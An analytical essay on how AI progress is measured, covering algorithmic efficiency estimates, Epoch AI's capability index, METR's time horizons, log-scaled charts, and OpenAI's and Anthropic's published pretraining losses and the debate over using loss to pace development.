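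Giving both models the same questions reduces the error, because luck in the choice of questions affects both alike. If the models differ on only 10% of questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, which is still more than the gain. Luck in training adds error too. The three 3-billion-parameter models described earlier differed by up to half a point in their average scores.

Together, these tiny gains can be worth a lot of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.79. At that rate, a gain of half a percentage point near 50% accuracy is worth about 6% more compute, and twenty such gains are worth about 3.2 times as much.

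Loss detects small changes better than test scores do, because it depends on the probability the model gives every token. But the two can disagree. One of Patel and Han's recipes, from the open model GPT-NeoX, had a lower loss on held-out text than GPT-2's recipe but a worse benchmark score at 10^19 FLOP, possibly because of noise in the test. Loss also doesn't measure gains from post-training.

### What outsiders can infer

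Companies keep many of their improvements secret, so outsiders have to infer them from finished models. Mertens and colleagues divided the differences in MMLU-Pro scores among compute, release date, developer and an unexplained remainder. Methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. Among major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for developer and date.

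These figures reflect more than secret techniques. Researchers often have to estimate the training compute of closed models, and any error in the estimate distorts the efficiency figure. A developer can also train a small model on text written by a larger one, which makes the small model look very efficient because researchers usually count only its own training compute. This may account for part of Microsoft's figure, since Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text.

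Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. But their calculation assumes that a better method gives the same gain at every scale. If some methods help more in large runs, the calculation credits part of their benefit to compute.

### A law or an average

Algorithmic efficiency has improved exponentially for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Progress might be this regular, even though individual gains are unpredictable, because developers make so many of them. If they found 100 independent improvements of similar size in an average year, chance would change the number by only about 10% from one year to the next, so a forecaster could predict the total without knowing what anyone would invent. Image recognition supports this view. The compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image test, halved about every 9 months, close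 to the rate for language, though the confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

Gundlach and colleagues, however, attribute most of the historical gain to two changes, too few for the random differences between them to average out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, may add up to only a tenfold gain. A smooth trend could then come mostly from the steady growth of compute, which gradually increased the value of a few old ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about twentyfold when compute is fixed at 10^16 FLOP.

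The trend also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. These models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

On the evidence so far, the trend is better described as an average than as a law. It comes from a period when the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold each year, so it gives little reason to expect the same gains if compute stopped growing. The argument for a law is stronger for data, where many separate refinements may matter more than one or two inventions, but Patel and Han tested this only on small models.

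Companies could test this. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that model, a gain of about 3.3. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP, the amount it used in 2025. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this one, a gain of 2.5. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is the part of the gain that depended on extra compute. Davidson expects this difference to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. He has asked them to publish the figures.

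## Single scales of general capability and what they miss

Mertens and colleagues could compare their models on one test, but few tests can compare models released many years apart. Old models score close to zero on hard benchmarks, and new ones score close to 100% on easy benchmarks. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with general scales of capability. Some scales combine many benchmarks into one score, and others express a model's ability as hours of human work.

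People who call capability hard to measure may mean that it has no agreed unit, so testers can tell which of two models is better but not by how much. They may mean that no adequate test exists, because the old tests have become too easy or because nobody can score the answers reliably. Or they may mean that there is no single quantity to measure, as with the large Alder and Birch models, one of which could add while the other could translate. Testers can agree on a unit and pay for better tests, but neither helps if there is no single quantity.

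### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns scores on 41 benchmarks into one number per model, as Epoch AI explains. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula is

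expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
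|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better, but it is of little use for models far above or below its difficulty.

The formula also makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the easier and 27% on the harder. The model's capability is 10 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart in difficulty. If a weaker model scores 50% on the easier benchmark and a stronger one scores 50% on the harder, their capabilities are also 20 points apart.

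Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities. Its Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force the index to rise smoothly with either.

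The scores can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can inflate a model's score by optimising for particular tests. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

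### One dominant factor and the remainder

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found this pattern across roughly 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, which reflected general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The next two, which emphasised reasoning and programming, raised the total to about 97%. Within each family of models, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families reached higher ability than others with the same compute.

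Other researchers collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions. They could predict a model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to 16 questions, with an average error below 7%. Their statistical model gave each language model several abilities instead of one, but 16 answers would not be enough if performance on each task were unrelated to performance on the others.

The share of variance that the first factor explains depends partly on which models researchers include. Suppose models differ in general ability and in special strengths, which are unrelated to it and have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points and account for 94% of the variance. Among the leading models of a single year, its standard deviation might be only 5 points, and it would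 account for half the variance. A general score is therefore more useful for tracking ten years of progress than for choosing between the two best current models.

The remainder also has some structure. Epoch AI's analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Relative to their overall level, these models were good at long tasks that involve using a computer and weaker at mathematics and interpreting images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers, which makes a single scale fit worse because some benchmarks that are hard for models are trivial for people. No single difficulty value is right for such a benchmark, so the analysis estimates four abilities for each test-taker.

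### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale with a more familiar unit. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The calculation fits this curve to each model's results:

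chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

This is the ECI formula, with the logarithm of h as the capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from models' scores, while METR bases it on the time people need. METR's method therefore assumes that tasks become harder for models at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without this assumption. Difficulty for models hardly changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside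 that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady improvement in models would look like a burst of progress as their horizons rose from 2 to 30 minutes.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis to account for this. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects all tasks alike multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks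 to its fastest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Tests that models outgrow

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out a week later and could do most of them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that METR had often guessed the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them.

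In November 2026, METR published results on new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The rate of growth is easier to establish than the horizon of any one model. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February, the same growth rate would have taken the best models to about 68 hours by early November, but if it was 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval, they would have reached about 30.

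Long tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that for 50 new 32-hour tasks, timing alone would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars if two specialists attempt each one. At METR's growth rate, an equally demanding set of tasks a year later would take ten times as long to time. Faisal notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates.

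Some important work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a few tasks METR included that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Anthropic's recent Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings rank models but can't be converted into hours, so METR can't calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

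Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check, so a general scale built from checkable tasks may overstate progress on such work.

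Results from real workplaces support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the published figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

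These ratios are too uncertain to use as conversion rates, because they depend on how ECI is converted to hours and on how test tasks differ from real ones. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could succeed 80% of the time. Still, only a very large error would remove a thirtyfold gap.

### Straight lines and stretched axes

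Whether progress looks smooth, steady or explosive depends partly on the scale. Rescaling the axis in the right way can make any rising curve straight. If a model family scores 1, 4, 9 and 16 in successive years, progress seems to be speeding up. The square roots of those scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which keep the models in the same order but show steady progress.

When Epoch AI launched its index (ECI), 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line in ECI was an exponential curve in hours. Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.6 and Opus 4.6 at 155.6. That difference implies a horizon 2.3 times as long, and METR's estimates of about 5 and 12 hours differ by a factor of 2.4. The estimates are consistent, but the step between the models looks much larger in hours than in ECI points. The roughly 10 weeks between the two releases added more hours to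 the horizon than all earlier AI research had, but less than a third as many ECI points as separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But the spacing comes from a formula that assumes scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. METR's hours are a real unit of time, but not necessarily a unit of ability. A mathematics student might need minutes for a problem that would take a beginner weeks, but few people would conclude that the student is a thousand times better at mathematics.

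Reasoning models do better when they have more compute to work through a problem before answering. Charts of this effect stretch the other axis, because developers usually plot scores against the logarithm of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on such a chart is less impressive than it looks, because each equal gain multiplies the cost. Suppose a model scores 50% when it spends $1 per problem and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in spending, up to 80% at $1,000. The scores form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis from $1 to $1,000, the first 10 points take up less than 1% of the width and the last 10 take up 90%.

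On ARC-AGI, versions of OpenAI's o3 tuned for the test scored 76% and 88%, while the earlier o1 scored between 25% and 32%. But the more expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and an untrained person could solve one for about $3. Because OpenAI never tested the two models at the same cost, the scores don't show how much of the gain came from a better model.

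Repeated attempts alone can produce a similar line. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and a program can recognise a right answer, the chance of success is 20% after 22 attempts, 50% after 69 and 80% after 160. Those points lie nearly on a line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis, although the model hasn't improved. Forethought therefore looks for a steeper slope or a higher ceiling as signs of better reasoning. A curve that only shifts to the left shows that the same performance requires fewer resources, by a constant factor.

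### Forecasting without natural units

No available measure of general capability has natural units. Loss comes closest, because bits have an exact meaning, but it measures prediction rather than general capability. Reaction time in people has a similar limitation, since halving it doesn't make someone twice as intelligent. Supporters of the single-law view compare capability to temperature, which once lacked natural units too. Mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different ways as they warm, so the size of a degree depended on which liquid a thermometer used. Thermodynamics eventually supplied a scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance, but there is no comparable theory for capability yet.

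Even so, the regularities aren't just a product of the chosen scale. Stretching an axis to straighten one benchmark's curve will not usually straighten forty others. If many benchmarks follow simple curves on one shared scale, that supports the idea of a common factor across the models' abilities, though it can't establish that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

The lack of a natural unit also doesn't stop researchers from predicting test scores. If Epoch AI stretched its scale and adjusted every benchmark's curve to match, the expected scores would stay the same. The choice of scale matters when forecasters extend a trend over time, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Forecasters can therefore test scales against each other. The longest time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to five hours in November 2025. A forecaster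 who expected it to keep growing by the same number of hours each month would have predicted 11 hours for November 2026. In January 2026, Cotra extended the exponential trend instead and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 came out, she thought this was much too low. By November, the newest models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, although METR had changed the set of tasks.

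## Loss and capability in the models of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their own models, figures that companies had rarely shared. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November to support his proposal for a common metric. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable.

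### Pachocki's argument and figures

Pachocki traces a model's intelligence to one process, training a predictor, so he regards progress in training better predictors as the key to understanding how AI advances. This conclusion also assumes that developers don't get better at drawing that intelligence out. If they do, two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do, even if all of their intelligence comes from pretraining.

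overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks that another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

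| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model with major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities. A rise from 40% to 47% compounds over a passage, so for 100 tokens of average difficulty, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does. Users can't learn much from either figure about what the models can do.

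The improvement may also be concentrated in a few tokens, because much of computer code is easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an expression. Suppose both models give 80% of the tokens a probability of 0.99. The remaining 20% then account for nearly all of the loss, and their typical probability about doubles, from 1.1% in the older model to 2.3% in the newer one. Other splits between easy and hard tokens would produce the same two averages.

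Pachocki's next range includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. At that loss, the model's average uncertainty equals that of a coin toss. There is no known reason for abilities to appear at this loss, and the same model would have a different loss with a different tokenizer.

It is also hard to judge how much room for improvement is left. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the avoidable loss if the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.3, but nearly half if it is 0.6.

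Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not reduce the model's perplexity. Testers measure loss on the next token of an existing text, so the model has no chance to reason first. A model that must answer a problem at once might give the right answer a probability of only 5%. If it can write out three steps and gets each right 95% of the time, it will succeed 86% of the time. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also admits the held-out data set is small. All the models predict the same text, so a small set adds less noise to comparisons between them than to any one model's loss, but it may not represent code in general.

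### The bend in early 2026

Three METR researchers plotted OpenAI's loss data against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

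Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the ratio as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The steep line covers less than a year of releases, and the slow line doesn't describe a steady decline. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out only months apart. Mowshowitz points out that it then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The curve looks more like a drop, a long plateau and another drop than a slow trend that suddenly sped up.

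Loss can follow a scaling law and still bend when plotted over time, because the law relates loss to compute, and a company's compute may not grow steadily. The table shows a hypothetical company whose loss follows the law 0.91 × C^(−0.05) exactly. C is effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better methods), with 2023 set to 1.

| Year | Effective compute | Loss | Fall during the year |
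|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.910 | |
| 2024 | 1.1 | 0.906 | 0.004 |
| 2025 | 1.2 | 0.902 | 0.004 |
| 2026 | 37 | 0.760 | 0.142 |

Plotted against the year, these losses bend sharply after 2025. Plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, they form a straight line.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the bend. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations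 should have to beat it.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the scaling law hard to test. Both companies plotted loss against time rather than compute. To check the law, a researcher would need the compute used for each model and an independent measure of how much the methods had improved. If the researcher estimated effective compute from the loss, any curve would fit. OpenAI's data are therefore consistent with a scaling law over compute but are not evidence for one.

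Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of its most advanced. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that outside estimates had been much higher. If outsiders overestimated the compute, they probably also underestimated how much Anthropic had gained from better methods. This is a reason to measure progress by loss rather than compute, since loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as greater scale. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz similarly called perplexity a much better basis than compute for pacing development.

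### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured loss. One of his concerns is that the test text is code. Developers have emphasised code more in recent training, so newer models may predict it much better without having improved as much at other things. Lourie and colleagues encountered this problem when they measured small models' loss on code.

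Some evidence against this comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, who did the work at the organisation Aether, measured losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. He reports that the three correlated strongly and that the choice between them made little difference to his results. But the correlation between individual data sets was not always as strong, and OpenAI used only text from its own codebase. A model trained on more code written in the company's own style could improve on that text more than on code in general. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

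The tokenizer is another possible source of error. OpenAI switched to a new one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would have had a loss of 0.956 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would then be a real improvement of around 5%, although the graph shows almost none. The slow part of the curve would be steeper and the contrast with 2026 smaller. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026.

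Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and Anthropic's data partly support his view. Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude model to the most capable system the company uses internally. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. They suggest the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

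Each company tests its models on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so the two curves cannot show which company has the better predictor, and Kaplan compares only their shapes. If one company's tokens carry 10% more information, every loss on its curve is 10% higher and every slope is 10% steeper, but the ratio between its later and earlier slopes is unchanged. A common limit at a loss of 0.70 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic unless both companies tested their models on the same text and adjusted for tokenizers.

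### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not account for reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he compared several models' losses with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal and oaoage report the same figures.

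| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. On Epoch AI's index, the time horizon roughly doubled with every 5 points. If the same holds for Anthropic's version of the index, a 22-point difference would mean a horizon about 20 times as long. The two scales seem close, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both.

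o1 probably uses the same base model as GPT-4o, or a very similar one, and OpenAI measures the loss of the base model, which would explain why the losses are equal. Reinforcement learning then could not have changed the loss figure, however much it improved o1, so the comparison isolates what post-training added. The comparison also contradicts the single-number claim if loss is the number, because someone who knew only the losses would have judged the models equally capable.

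The comparison is weak evidence about how well loss tracks the quality of base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 provide a better test, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher, as Pachocki would expect. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 corresponds to a fall in loss from 0.904 to about 0.842. Two models can't establish a reliable rate, and GPT-4.5's post-training may have differed in other ways. Even so, the results suggest that GPT-4.5's lower loss helped, and that it scored below o3 because it lacked reasoning training.

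Kaplan concludes that loss tends to provide "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss shows that a model has learned a lot from text, but post-training can make it more capable by an amount the loss doesn't measure. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

### Trend breaks at different times

In mid-to-late 2024, OpenAI's models began to gain general capability faster while their loss stayed almost flat, which would not be expected if loss drove capability. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts, that the best ECI scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in that period, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for the change, and there was no similar speed-up at Anthropic that year. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that,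 apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

The opposite happened in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, a similar scale, showed a break. Techkoll describes a research note of 5 December in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR tried to explain this. They think loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence, so they would have expected a break in the indexes too.

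They suggest that capability also depends on how well a model uses a long output. A model that makes good use of thousands of tokens of reasoning can score higher even if its base model has barely improved. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so the scores reflect both the base model and its use of long outputs. Suppose a company gained 14 index points from better reasoning and 2 from lower loss in 2025, then 6 from better reasoning and 10 from lower loss in 2026. Its index would rise by 16 points in both years, but its loss curve would bend sharply.

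These numbers are invented, and METR describes the explanation only as a possibility, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation requires gains from reasoning to have slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and compute from reasoning to pretraining, but it would also be a convenient coincidence. A simpler explanation, based on Ord's concern, is that loss on OpenAI's code improved more than general ability did. The indexes' scales may also be spaced in a way that makes a real acceleration look smaller.

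The slope of Anthropic's ECI trend roughly doubled in late 2025, and many people attributed this to AI agents that help with the company's programming. nostalgebraist thinks the cause may instead be large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. He notes that nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents were not good enough then. But Anthropic's loss was also falling throughout this period, so the timing alone can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. The evidence from OpenAI in 2024 is clearer, because capability began to rise faster while loss stayed flat.

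### Gains at fixed loss in open-weight models

Ivanov estimated how much capability grows when loss stays the same. He took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his hardware. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text that was newer than any of the training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula:

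ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The constant c is the number of points that models gain each year at a fixed loss.

| Trend | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| Open-weight reasoning models at fixed loss | 6.9 (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0) |
| Best open-weight reasoning models | 13.3 (90% confidence interval 11.6 to 14.9) |
| Best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI | 16.6 |

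Models at the same loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If two companies released models 18 months apart with equally good base models, the formula predicts that the later one would score about 10 points higher. The best open-weight score rose by about 20 points over the same 18 months.

Both sides of the dispute can find support in this result. Loss and date together explained 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), which is a good fit for a formula with two simple quantities. Someone who takes the single-law view can argue that the capability gains in these models are related, and that about half of the progress at the frontier went with lower loss. Someone who takes the many-gains view can reply that date is a proxy for all the improvements that loss leaves out, and that these contributed the other half. The formula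 predicts only a general score, so it can't show whether models with the same loss and date have the same particular abilities.

The date term includes post-training and anything else that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as more compute at the time of use, or developers' growing skill at optimising for benchmarks. It may also include some pretraining. If newer base models learned from better text on mathematics and science, they could be more useful after post-training without predicting Ivanov's test texts any better. The 6.9 points would then overstate how much progress would continue if every company stopped improving its base models.

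The estimate also assumes that loss and date contribute separately, so that a year of other improvements adds as many points to a weak base model as to a strong one. Pachocki's argument gives a reason to doubt this. If post-training mostly draws out abilities learned in pretraining, it should eventually have none left to draw out, and gains at a fixed loss would shrink. Ivanov's 19 models cover only 18 months, which is too short a period to show whether that happens.

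Ivanov writes that if the result applied to other companies, which he calls "far from given", a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The size of this slowdown also depends on the scale used to measure progress. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, a gain of 13.3 points a year multiplies it by about 250 in three years, and a gain of 6.9 points a year multiplies it by about 18.

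### Naming the ability in advance

Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and his complaint applies to Pachocki's figures. Pachocki connected a loss of 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics only after a model had produced such mathematics. Before then, a forecaster who knew that OpenAI would reach 0.76 would have had no established way to tell whether the model would prove theorems, run a business or do neither.

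Abilities could depend on loss even if the complaint is correct. Du and colleagues found loss thresholds for some tasks, but only among models trained on the same text. OpenAI's training methods changed a great deal between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76. That model's mathematical results presumably also came partly from reasoning training, which its loss does not reflect. A model with the same loss but the post-training of 2023 might not have achieved them.

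Pachocki's forecast concerns a range that OpenAI had not yet reached when he wrote. The company would get from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months at the rate METR estimated for 2026, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate. But "transformative capabilities" is too vague to test his view, because some impressive new ability is likely to appear in any half-year of rapid progress. A better test would specify the ability, the score expected at a given loss, and the post-training. OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's pass rates on coding problems came closer to this, but OpenAI based it on compute rather than loss.

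### Ways to change the loss without changing the model's abilities

Companies would have a reason to report a low loss if they wanted to look advanced, or a high one if they were subject to a limit. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how easily a model's loss can misrepresent its ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some of the real text a probability of zero, yet it could be as capable as any other model. He suspects that companies could find less absurd versions of this example.

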